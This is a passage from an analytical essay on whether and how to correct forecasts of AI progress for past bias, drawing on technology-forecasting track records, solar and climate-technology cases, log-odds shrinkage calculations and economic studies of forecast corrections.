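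Forecasters' habits are easier to check because there is no need to wait for outcomes. The LEAP experts' spring 2026 forecast for METR's time horizon implied the old seven-month doubling time. If their next forecast implies a four-month doubling time, anyone who still adjusts it upward for past underestimation will be counting the same acceleration twice.

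## What does the forecasting record of other technologies suggest?

The recent record of AI forecasts is short, and many of the errors in it share causes. Forecasters who want more evidence can turn to a reference class, a set of past cases used as a guide to a new one. They can take a starting expectation from the class and then adjust it using AI's own results.

AI forecasts can plausibly be grouped with several classes of past forecasts, whose track records differ. Large reviews of technology forecasts find little bias toward dates that are too early or too late. AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected far too much progress, while energy analysts greatly underestimated solar power for more than a decade.

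### Did the predicted inventions arrive?

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise barely helped, and predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

The best-known list of this kind is from 1967, when the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade them. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" through "Okay" and "Not Yet" to "What were they thinking?", and a forecast passed if its average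 rating was "Okay" or better.

About 45 of the 100 innovations arrived by 2000. Businesses came to use computers everywhere, and satellites broadcast directly to homes, but nobody hibernates for months or mines with nuclear explosives. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive by 2000, they expected about twice as many as did. Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading but thinks this one is probably right.

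About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication came true, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright attributes the difference to computing's steady trends in cost and performance, which forecasters could already extend in 1967.

The economist John Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change would have expected far more progress in materials, transport and medicines than happened, and too little in electronics.

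A list of predicted inventions can't show how often forecasters underestimated progress. Graders check only whether each invention on the list arrived, so they miss the ones that nobody predicted. They also count a prediction as a success if the invention arrived 20 years earlier than forecast.

### Did they arrive on time?

Measuring bias in both directions requires comparing predicted dates with actual ones. One group of American analysts has done this three times, first at the Tauri Group and then under its later name, Bryce. The first study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), graded about 300 forecasts. A forecast succeeded if its error was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003.

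Carie Mullins led a larger study for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them. A third study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Only 128 were about technology, and the rest covered topics such as population, energy and the economy.

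Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used a different rule. They took 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and asked ten senior US Army scientists whether each technology existed yet. A technology counted if it was on sale or if a prototype had been tested anywhere in the world. The scientists could also give partial credit.

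| Review | Forecasts checked | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | About 45% right | Mostly expected too much |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | 38–39% right up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that | Balanced |
| Mullins, 2012 study | 1,055 | Six of eight methods beat guessing | Events came sooner than predicted |
| Mullins, 2018 study | 435 | 35% right | Balanced |
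| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 76% right on average | Early arrivals not counted as errors |

Kott and Perconti's score is much higher than the others partly because of the rule. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain drone by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as right. Under Fye's rule it would be wrong, because it came before 2013. (Kott and Perconti also found a gap like Albright's, with an average of 87% for information technologies and 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour.)

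*Some historical evaluations of forecasting* notes that only one of the five studies, the 2012 one, found that events generally came earlier than forecast. That study is also the largest and is entirely about technology, so it gives some support to adjusting upward.

### The events that never happened

All the findings about dates are limited because an error in years can be calculated only for events that have happened. In the 2018 study, after 12 extreme cases were removed, Mullins could calculate this error for 236 of the remaining 423 forecasts. On average, those events happened about a year earlier than predicted, with a typical miss of six years in either direction. That average excludes the other 187 forecasts, or 44%.

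Nearly all of the 58 forecasts that came from asking experts are from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Only 19 of the forecast events have dates, and on average they came more than six years earlier than the experts expected. The experts therefore seem too cautious if the other 39 forecasts are left out, but counting those 39 as too optimistic reverses the conclusion.

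Some of the 187 missing events are forecasts about populations or economies rather than technologies that failed to arrive, and those misses may not have an obvious direction. Still, including the missing technologies would move the record toward overprediction, and the same is probably true of the 2012 study if it calculated errors in the same way. The record is therefore "balanced" only on the timing of events that happened, while forecasters were too optimistic about whether events would happen at all.

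Questions about when AI will first do something, such as the Olympiad question, have the same weakness. Most benchmark questions don't, because forecasters predict a score on a fixed date.

Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 study while at Open Philanthropy, later concluded that such exercises teach very little. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he complains that old forecasts are usually vague and seldom include probabilities. One from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could mean many different things. It is also hard to tell whether a forecaster did well, because there is rarely a simple method to compare them with. Mullins compared the forecasts with random guesses, which would have been right 21% of the time, but Muehlhauser doesn't find that comparison convincing.

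The record of other technologies therefore supports starting with the expectation that predicted dates are roughly unbiased, but with little confidence. The record is more useful for choosing a forecasting method. In the 2018 study, forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion.

Extrapolating a trend is less reliable when the forecaster also assumes what the trend will produce. Dan Luu graded the predictions of several futurists and found only 7% of Ray Kurzweil's accurate. Kurzweil relied heavily on continued exponential progress, but many of his predictions were about products and habits, which don't follow automatically from faster chips.

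### AI's early promises

AI's own forecasting record begins with predictions that were too optimistic. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth College project that gave the field its name thought a small group of scientists could make a significant advance on problems such as machine language use in one summer. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the participants, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 years for one to beat the champion. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. By about 1982, according to Silva's *We Have Been Here Before*, he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

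These stories are the usual evidence that AI predictions run ahead of reality. The most cited attempt to go beyond them is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed.

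The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed. The comparison with failed predictions has a different problem. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failed ones are the early, short-range part of the same collection. Even if they resemble the rest, that doesn't show that today's predictions will fail too.

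There is also doubt about how optimistic the field was. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that the evidence for extreme early optimism in this collection comes from six public statements. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 people in the field, and their answers were not much more optimistic than those in modern surveys. The comparison is rough because Michie gave them no options between 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* concludes that researchers did not simply say "twenty years" every year after Dartmouth.

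Selection biases public predictions about AI toward early dates. As AI Impacts explains, optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and people are more likely to publish an optimistic prediction than a dull one. A correction based on Minsky's public statements may therefore be too large to apply to an anonymous survey of his colleagues.

### Why that correction failed after 2012

*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) discusses the common view that AI has been repeatedly overhyped, and that we should therefore discount new predictions. By then AI had changed, because AlexNet's success at recognising images in 2012 had persuaded researchers to build large neural networks, which kept improving as companies spent more on computation.

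Simon and Newell's chess prediction took four times as long to come true as they expected. If forecasters had then multiplied every predicted wait by four, Lifland's 2022 forecast for Olympiad gold would have moved from 2033 to 2066, making it 41 years too late instead of 8.

Even a milder discount for past hype would have made Hypermind's 2023 forecast for MATH less accurate. Its forecasters predicted 21%, and halving that would have put them even further below the actual 69.6%.

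The rule fails partly because the technology changed, and partly because everyone in the field knew about the early promises and many had become more cautious as a result. Discounting the forecasts of superforecasters who already suspected hype would have corrected twice for the overoptimism of the 1960s.

Minsky and Simon were also predicting something different, the arrival of human-level AI decades ahead, whereas most of the forecasts that failed after 2016 were about test scores a few years away. People could still be expecting human-level AI too early while underestimating next year's benchmark scores.

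### Solar power

Solar power is the clearest case of forecasters underestimating a technology for a long time. For more than a decade, the central scenario in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* usually projected that the world would keep installing solar panels at about the current yearly rate, or only a little faster. Actual installations grew by an average of about 28% a year, from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to 50 in 2015, 100 in 2018 and roughly 550 in 2024.

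By 2015, Metayer, Breyer and Fell had documented the problem in a detailed comparison of the agency's past projections with what countries had built. The IEA raised its projections repeatedly, but not by enough. Its 2023 outlook projected that yearly installations would reach about 500 gigawatts in 2030, and the world passed that figure in 2024. The underestimation therefore continued for at least eight years after the comparison was published.

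The IEA responds that these are scenarios, not forecasts. They show what would happen under the policies that governments have adopted or announced, and governments kept adopting stronger ones. This is a fair explanation for some of the gap. But an analyst who knows that policies usually get stronger can allow for it, and many readers used the central scenario as a forecast.

A simple correction would have worked well here. Suppose installations start at 100 units and grow 28% a year, while the agency always predicts that they will stay at the latest figure.

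| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 100 | 128 |
| Outcome | 128 | 164 |
| Signed error | +28 | +36 |
| Error after adding the previous year's miss | – | +8 |

Adding the first year's miss to the second projection removes more than three quarters of the error. The rest remains because the misses grow with the industry. Correcting the growth rate instead would have left no error in this example.

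Costs also fell faster than people expected. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of predicting the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. They compared asking experts with extending past costs using a formula in which costs fall steadily either with time or with each doubling of total production.

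The formulas' ranges contained the true 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the formulas' central estimates were closer to it. Yet both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector.

Solar resembles AI in some ways, since both have measurable trends and attract money as they succeed. But people cite solar because forecasts underestimated it so persistently. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* mentions mobile phones and computers as other technologies that exceeded expectations, but adds that technology forecasts are still too optimistic in general. If forecasters compare AI only with famous underestimates, they will always conclude that they should adjust upward. Solar shows that a known bias can last for years, but nobody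 seems to have counted how often that happens.

### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament also made forecasts about climate technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, two of the outcomes for 2024 were especially disappointing.

| Question for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
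| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters and experts who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture in the same tournament. Hydrogen cost 1.7 times what the superforecasters expected and 2.1 times what the experts expected. Their forecasts for carbon capture were too high by factors of 32 and 60.

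In both fields, the domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on these climate questions, where it was slow. So the experts' record on AI could reflect a general tendency to expect more progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI. Applying a correction learned from the superforecasters' AI errors to their climate forecasts would have made those forecasts more optimistic and increased both misses.

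These technologies are built in fewer, larger units than solar panels, which may explain the errors. Factories make panels by the million, and manufacturers can learn from each one how to make the next more cheaply. In 2024, capturing carbon from the air depended on a few large plants, so a delay at one of them could make a forecast badly wrong. AI software is more like solar panels in this respect, but it runs on data centres, which are more like carbon capture plants.

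The tournament also compared forecasters with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Muehlhauser found this kind of comparison missing from older studies. Across the 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The group median may have beaten the no-change rule but didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

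### Weighing a long general record against a short specific one

The general record is the best of these starting points because it comes from systematic samples, while the other two classes consist largely of cases that people remember for being wrong. A forecaster who starts from it would expect a forecast to be about as likely to be too low as too high.

AI's own results should change that expectation more quickly if forecasting errors differ a lot between technologies. If forecasters made similar errors about every technology, the general record would provide nearly all the evidence we need, and a few AI surprises would probably be luck. But solar power, green hydrogen and carbon capture suggest that some technologies are persistently underestimated and others persistently overestimated, in which case a few results from AI are more informative than hundreds from elsewhere.

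One way to weigh the general record is to count it as a certain number of earlier AI forecasts. Suppose it counts as four, two of them too low and two too high. If the next two independent AI forecasts are both too low, four of the six are too low, so the estimated chance that another will be too low is 67%. The table applies the same method to other starting points. The 20% and 80% starting points are invented figures for classes like early AI promises and solar power, respectively.

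| Starting chance that a forecast is too low | After two independent misses, both too low | After ten, all too low |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (early AI) | 47% | 77% |
| 50% (technology in general) | 67% | 86% |
| 80% (solar power) | 87% | 94% |

The choice of reference class changes the answer by 40 percentage points when there are only two results and by 17 when there are ten. People who disagree about whether AI is more like solar power or its own past will therefore keep disagreeing until the specific record gets longer.

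The weight of four is a judgement based on how much technologies seem to differ. If forecasting errors were nearly balanced for most technologies, a weight of 20 would be suitable, and two misses would raise the estimate from 50% to only 55%.

If the four recent underestimates by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's experts count as about two independent ones, the middle row gives a 67% chance that their next forecast about mathematics or programming will also be too low. That supports some upward adjustment, but its size depends on how large the errors were and how far to shrink their average to account for uncertainty.

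## How large should a correction be?

A forecaster can turn past errors into a correction by averaging them, estimating how much of the average could be luck, and adding only part of it to the next forecast. The AI Digest survey for 2025 included four benchmarks with scores in per cent. Four results are too few to establish how biased the respondents were, but they can illustrate the calculation and how much its result depends on its assumptions.

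### Why not add percentage points?

On those four benchmarks, AI scored an average of 6.6 percentage points above the median forecasts. Adding 6.6 points to a new forecast seems reasonable if the forecast is 60%, but it would turn 95% into an impossible 101.6% and more than quadruple a forecast of 2%.

Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

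log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a benchmark, p is the share of problems the AI solves. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has about 1.39, and 20% has about −1.39. Log-odds grow without limit as a score approaches 100%, so no correction can push a forecast above 100%. On this scale the four forecasts were 0.27 too low on average. Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds, and adding 0.27 multiplies them by about 1.3.

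| Original forecast | After adding 6.6 points | After adding 0.27 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 26.6% | 24.7% |
| 60% | 66.6% | 66.2% |
| 95% | 101.6% | 96.1% |

The methods agree in the middle of the scale but differ near the ends. Revenue has no upper limit, so correcting a revenue forecast requires ordinary logarithms, which means multiplying the forecast by a factor.

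### Averaging the errors

The signed error is the log-odds of the outcome minus the log-odds of the forecast. Epoch AI reported the forecasts and outcomes below.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast in log-odds | Outcome in log-odds | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 1.99 | 1.44 | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 0.49 | 1.52 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 0.41 | 0.97 | +0.57 |
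| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | −0.41 | −0.38 | +0.03 |

The four errors average 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If they are independent, chance would typically move their average by 0.34 (0.68 / √4), which is more than the average itself.

The average is also sensitive to small decisions about the data.

| Change | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.27 |
| Use the first published OSWorld score of 66.3% | 0.19 |
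| Add RE-Bench, treating 1.8 as its maximum | 0.23 |
| Leave out Cybench | 0.02 |
| Treat 90% as the maximum on SWE-bench Verified | 0.01 |

The last change matters because log-odds depend on how far a score is from the maximum. If faulty questions make 90% the highest possible score, a forecast of 88% meant that AI would solve nearly every solvable question, and the actual score fell well short. The real limit could be even lower, since the many models Epoch AI has run on this benchmark have together solved 87% of the problems, slightly less than the median respondent expected from a single system. A forecaster who uses log-odds near the top of a benchmark should first estimate its practical maximum.

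### Shrinking the average

The average error is partly bias and partly luck, and only the bias should carry over to the next forecast. Statisticians estimate the part that carries over by shrinking the average toward what they would have expected without it. If that expectation is zero, the formula is

correction = average error × τ² / (τ² + v)

The variance of the average, v, is about 0.12 in this case. τ (tau) measures how large a bias the forecaster thought plausible before seeing the errors. A τ of 0.5 means the forecaster saw roughly a two-in-three chance that the bias was between −0.5 and +0.5. When a group with a bias of +0.5 forecasts a score of 50%, the result is typically about 62%.

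If τ is 0.5, the fraction is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.12), or 0.68, and the correction is 0.27 × 0.68, or about 0.18. A new forecast of 60% has log-odds of 0.41. Adding the correction gives 0.59, which converts back to about 64%.

The formula describes regression to the mean. If AI Digest surveyed the same people about four new benchmarks, their bias would remain but their luck would probably be different, so the best guess for their next average error is 0.18 instead of 0.27. The less evidence there is, the more luck could have contributed. For someone who knew only the Cybench error, which was 1.03 with a variance of 0.46, the formula gives a correction of 0.36. Even that is too large if they chose Cybench because it was the biggest miss, since luck usually accounts for a larger part of the biggest miss than of the others.

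### Allowing for correlation

The calculation so far assumes that the four errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, half of their variance comes from something they share, such as one unexpectedly good model. That shared part doesn't affect the differences between the errors. The variance of 0.46 measured from those differences is therefore only the unshared half, and the shared half is also 0.46.

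Averaging four errors divides the unshared part by four, to 0.12, but leaves the shared part at 0.46, so v rises from 0.12 to 0.58. The fraction falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.58), or 0.30, which reduces the correction to about 0.08. A forecast of 60% then becomes 62%.

The table shows the correction and the new value of a 60% forecast for other choices of τ.

| τ | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
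|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.09, giving 62.2% | 0.03, giving 60.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.18, giving 64.3% | 0.08, giving 61.9% |
| 1 | 0.24, giving 65.6% | 0.17, giving 64.0% |

Applying the full average, without shrinkage, would give 66.2%, so the assumptions about correlation and prior beliefs change this forecast by less than six points. These respondents were nearly right on average, and the assumptions would matter more for a group with larger errors.

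A statistician with records from many groups could estimate τ from how much the groups' average errors differ beyond what chance explains. There are too few independent AI records to do that well. A forecaster could also shrink the correction toward a value other than zero, such as a positive number if they think AI forecasts resemble those for solar power.

The estimated bias is itself very uncertain. With τ at 0.5, the chance that these respondents were biased toward slow progress at all is about 74% if their errors are independent and 58% if the correlation is 0.5. (Both figures assume bell curves and treat the measured variance as exact, although four errors are far too few to measure it well.)

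### Correcting the probability of an event

The subtraction doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, because an event that happens has an outcome of 100%, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. A forecaster can instead find the single shift in log-odds that, applied to every forecast, makes the expected number of events equal the actual number. If ten events were each forecast at 20% and four happened, the right shift is about 0.98, which turns 20% into 40%.

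This method can also fail on small samples. Respondents to the same survey gave chances of 60%, 65% and 30% that OpenAI would raise three of its risk ratings, and it raised all three. No finite shift can make the expected number equal three, because every forecast would have to be 100%. Shrinkage avoids this problem by treating very large biases as implausible from the start. With τ at 0.5 and the three events treated as independent, the most probable shift is about 0.31, which would change the forecasts to 67%, 72% and 37%.

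### Letting the correction vary with the forecast

Some forecasters are too low when they predict low values and too high when they predict high ones, so that no single constant fits. In 1969 the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed a test that allows for this, by fitting a line to past forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = a + b × forecast + noise

For a forecaster with neither kind of bias, a is 0 and b is 1. If b is less than 1, the forecasts are too spread out. A corrected forecast is b times the original forecast, plus a.

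Fitting the line to the log-odds of the four benchmarks gives a = 0.48 and b = 0.65. This correction would raise a forecast of 20% to about 40% and lower one of 95% to about 92%. These numbers are unreliable because four points are too few to estimate two parameters. The standard error of b is about 0.4, so b could easily be 1.

The economist Henri Theil showed how to split the average squared error into three parts. One comes from the forecasts being wrong on average, one from b differing from 1, and the rest from scatter that no straight line removes. For the four benchmarks, the shares are about 17%, 21% and 61%. Even a forecaster who had known the average error in advance could have cut the squared error by only about 17% by correcting for it.

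### Uplifts for railways and roads

Governments have used bias corrections on construction projects for over 20 years. Planners tend to underestimate costs and building times, which the British government calls optimism bias. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) set out uplifts, or percentages to add to the estimates, for British transport projects.

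The method is known as reference class forecasting. An analyst collects past projects of the same type, works out how far each went over its estimate, and reads off the uplift that gives the desired chance of staying within budget. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) gives these cost overruns. (The means leave out the most extreme 5% at each end.)

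| Type | Projects | Median overrun | Mean overrun | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 19% | 30% | 60% |
| Roads | 977 | 16% | 22% | 47% |
| Information technology | 5,303 | 0% | 42% | 50% |

A railway with an estimated cost of £100 million would therefore need a budget of £119 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £160 million for an 80% chance. The larger sum includes a margin of safety, so it isn't a best guess of the cost.

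The computing projects show how an average can mislead. Only about four in ten went over budget, but some of those went far over, so adding the mean overrun of 42% to every estimate would make most of them worse. Hypermind's first-year AI forecasts had the same problem on a small scale, since most of their average error came from the MATH benchmark.

The Department for Transport's review cites studies of dams, wind farms and 420 Turkish buildings in which this method made estimates more accurate or more reliable. The consultancy that wrote the review also supplied much of the data behind the uplifts, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Under the review's conditions, the past projects must resemble the new one, the projects must be fairly large, and there should be about 20 to 30 of them. Four AI benchmarks are far too few, and the correlation between them reduces the effective number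 further.

Bias in construction estimates can also last because a planner who wants a railway approved benefits from a low estimate, and experience doesn't remove that incentive. Most AI forecasters would prefer to be right, so their biases are more likely to fade as they learn.

### Do corrections improve later forecasts?

Economists have repeatedly tested correcting forecasts for past errors, because surveys of professional forecasters go back decades. A fair test uses only errors that someone could have known at the time. In *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore (2026) ran such a test on American inflation forecasts from 1980 to 2018, adding the average error of the previous five or ten years to each new forecast.

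The corrections mostly made the forecasts less accurate. The typical error (the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight) grew by 12% when Croushore used five years of past errors and by 21.5% when he used ten. When he added only half of the average error, the typical error fell by 1% with five years and grew by 7% with ten. He also tried other ways of handling revised data and other rules about when to correct, and halving the correction helped in all 12 versions. The best version reduced the typical error by 6%, which chance could explain.

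The forecasts had almost no bias over the full period. They were too high for some years and too low for others, and each bias tended to disappear once forecasters understood what had changed. By the time forecasters could detect a bias from past errors, it was often already shrinking.

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* (Eva and Winkler, 2023) tested many more forecasts. Adding the average past error made forecasts worse for 11 of 12 economic quantities, including growth, unemployment and inflation. For one measure of inflation, the squared error rose by 42%. But the same correction improved the forecasts of all eight interest rates, and reduced the squared error by about 30% for ten-year US government bonds. Interest rates fell for decades, and forecasters kept underestimating the fall. Adding the average error also gave more accurate forecasts than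 the Mincer and Zarnowitz line for all eight rates.

A correction would make AI forecasts more accurate if their errors resemble those in interest rate forecasts, but less accurate if they resemble those in inflation forecasts. The errors in solar power forecasts look like the interest rate errors. The record of AI forecasts is still too short to tell, although the repeated underestimates by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's experts suggest that errors in forecasts for mathematics and programming also resemble the interest rate errors.

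The AI forecasts that have already resolved allow a small test. Hypermind's four errors in 2022 average 0.58 in log-odds, which shrinks to 0.31 if τ is 0.5 and the errors are independent. Adding 0.31 to AI Digest's forecasts for 2025 would have reduced their typical error by 9%, while adding the full 0.58 would have increased it by 3%. But the full correction would have done better on Hypermind's second MMLU forecast, raising it from 72.5% to 82.5%, compared with 78% for the shrunken correction. The actual result was 86.4%. These are only five questions and two different groups of forecasters, so they illustrate the trade-off but can't show which correction is better in general.

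Another common rule is to correct only when a statistical test detects a bias. *Debiasing forecasts* (2003) found that always correcting was better, even when the test's assumptions held. Croushore found the opposite for full corrections of inflation forecasts, which did less harm when made only after a test designed for unstable biases detected one. The results probably differ because correcting before the evidence is conclusive is worthwhile for a steady bias but often not for a temporary one. Shrinkage avoids this all-or-nothing choice. The AI Digest errors would not be significant under any ordinary test, so a forecaster who relied on one would make no correction, whereas the shrinkage formula still gives a correction of 0.08 to 0.18.

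### Widening the range

A forecaster who doubts that past errors will keep their direction can still use their size to set a range around a forecast. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack et al., 2017) compared this approach with shifting the forecast itself, using official US projections of 18 quantities, such as gas prices and electricity sales. Shifting the projections by the median past error made most of them less accurate. It worked much better to leave each projection unchanged and draw a bell curve around it, with a width based on the past errors. For every quantity, the resulting range described the uncertainty better than the government's published high and low scenarios.

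The same can be done for the forecast of 60%, whose 80% range should allow for both the noise in individual results and the uncertainty about the bias. With τ at 0.5, the range runs from about 41% to 82% if the errors are independent, and from about 30% to 86% if their correlation is 0.5. The correction moved the centre by two to four points, so the width of the range matters far more for many purposes.

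Widening the range is a poor substitute for moving the central forecast when the bias is large and steady. Only 58% of the survey's 80% ranges for revenue contained the result. If the central forecasts had been right on average, ranges about 1.6 times as wide would have been enough to contain 80% of results. But revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, so the central forecasts needed to move up as well.

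### Giving better forecasters more weight

Another option is to give more weight to the forecasters with the best records instead of adjusting each forecast. This works only if differences in skill are large enough to distinguish from luck. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups of participants in the 2022 tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, and using it doesn't require identifying the best forecasters.

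Track records regress to the mean as well. A forecaster who comes first out of 400 on a dozen questions is probably skilled but almost certainly also had some luck, so the extra weight given to their forecasts should shrink toward an equal share. Highly ranked forecasters can also get individual questions wrong, as AI Futures Project staff did in AI Digest's survey.

In the tournament, accuracy on short-range questions also had almost no relationship with beliefs about long-range risks. Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on benchmark questions may improve benchmark forecasts, but we can't assume it also improves timelines.

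### Extending the trend

It is worth checking whether someone's judgement beats a simple extension of the trend before correcting it, since individual participants' forecasts in the 2022 tournament didn't. Kaack and colleagues found that even assuming no change from the latest figure beat the official energy projection for 10 of the 18 quantities, mainly because several long-running trends had recently flattened.

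For a benchmark, the trend should be a straight line in log-odds. Suppose a score rises from 30% to 50% in a year. Adding the same amount of log-odds each year gives 70%, 84% and 93%, which follows the usual pattern of slower gains near the top. Adding 20 points a year instead gives 70%, 90% and an impossible 110%.

Extrapolation has an advantage over a bias correction because it uses the latest results directly and doesn't depend on what forecasters believed. It would have helped the respondents who underestimated Cybench because they thought it looked hard. It helps little on a new benchmark, which may have only one or two scores. The FrontierMath score was 40.7% at the end of 2025, but the Epoch AI researcher who reviewed the survey had expected it to clearly exceed 50% and thought even 75% was reasonable. The reasons included a simulation based on the little data available and the sudden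 jump that OpenAI's o3 had produced.

It is sensible to start from the trend where there is one, let forecasters depart from it for stated reasons, and then correct those departures if past ones have tended to err in one direction. If forecasters' estimates are too low only because they fall below the trend, moving them up to it removes the bias, and no further correction is needed.

### Correcting the same error twice

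Several people may handle a forecast, and each may know about the past underestimates and correct for them. Suppose a group's unadjusted forecasts are 0.5 too low in log-odds. On a question where the group would have said 50%, adding 0.5 gives the correct forecast of 62%. If the group makes that correction, and the organisation that publishes the forecast and a careful reader each add another 0.5, the forecast rises to 82%.

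| Stage | Forecast | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 50% | +12 points |
| After the group's correction | 62% | 0 |
| After the publisher's correction | 73% | −11 points |
| After the reader's correction | 82% | −20 points |

Each correction is reasonable by itself, but together they produce an error larger than the original one. FrontierMath shows how this could happen. Respondents who answered before o3 had a median forecast of about 28%, and adding the earlier correction of 0.18 in log-odds would have moved it to 32%, closer to the result. Those who answered after o3 had already raised their forecasts to about 45%, and the same correction would have moved them to about 50%, further from the result.

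The British government has a rule against correcting construction estimates twice for the same risk. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* describes an unusual engineering project estimated to cost £100 million. Planners add an uplift of 66%, then discover a specific risk that could cost £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. The estimate rises to £110 million, but the uplift falls from £66 million to £36 million because it had already covered risks of that kind.

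AI forecasters can do the same when they fix a known cause of error. In the 2025 survey, AI companies earned 1.9 times the median revenue forecast, but that forecast would have been 1.4 times as high if forecasters had started from the right figure instead of an outdated one. Anyone who now uses an up-to-date figure has already corrected for that part, so the remaining error (1.9 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.4) would justify multiplying by at most 1.4, and by less after shrinkage.

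## Should the same correction apply to every kind of forecast?

A single correction makes sense only if forecasters make roughly the same mistake about everything. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested this with questions about AI that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of research papers on certain topics, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

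Taken together, the 69 forecasts had no detectable bias. But forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and paper counts, so adding the same correction to every forecast would have made many of them worse.

### How opposite errors cancel out

Prieto found the percentile of each forecast's probability distribution at which the outcome fell, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. A well-calibrated forecaster's percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest departure from that even spread. For example, half of the outcomes should fall below the 50th percentile, so if only 30% do, the gap there is 20 points. With 69 questions, the largest gap has to exceed about 16 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, and it didn't.

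This test can miss large errors that point in opposite directions. Suppose the outcomes for half the questions are spread evenly over the top half of their forecast distributions, and the outcomes for the other half are spread evenly over the bottom half. The first group of forecasts is much too low and the second is much too high, but the combined percentiles are spread evenly, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated.

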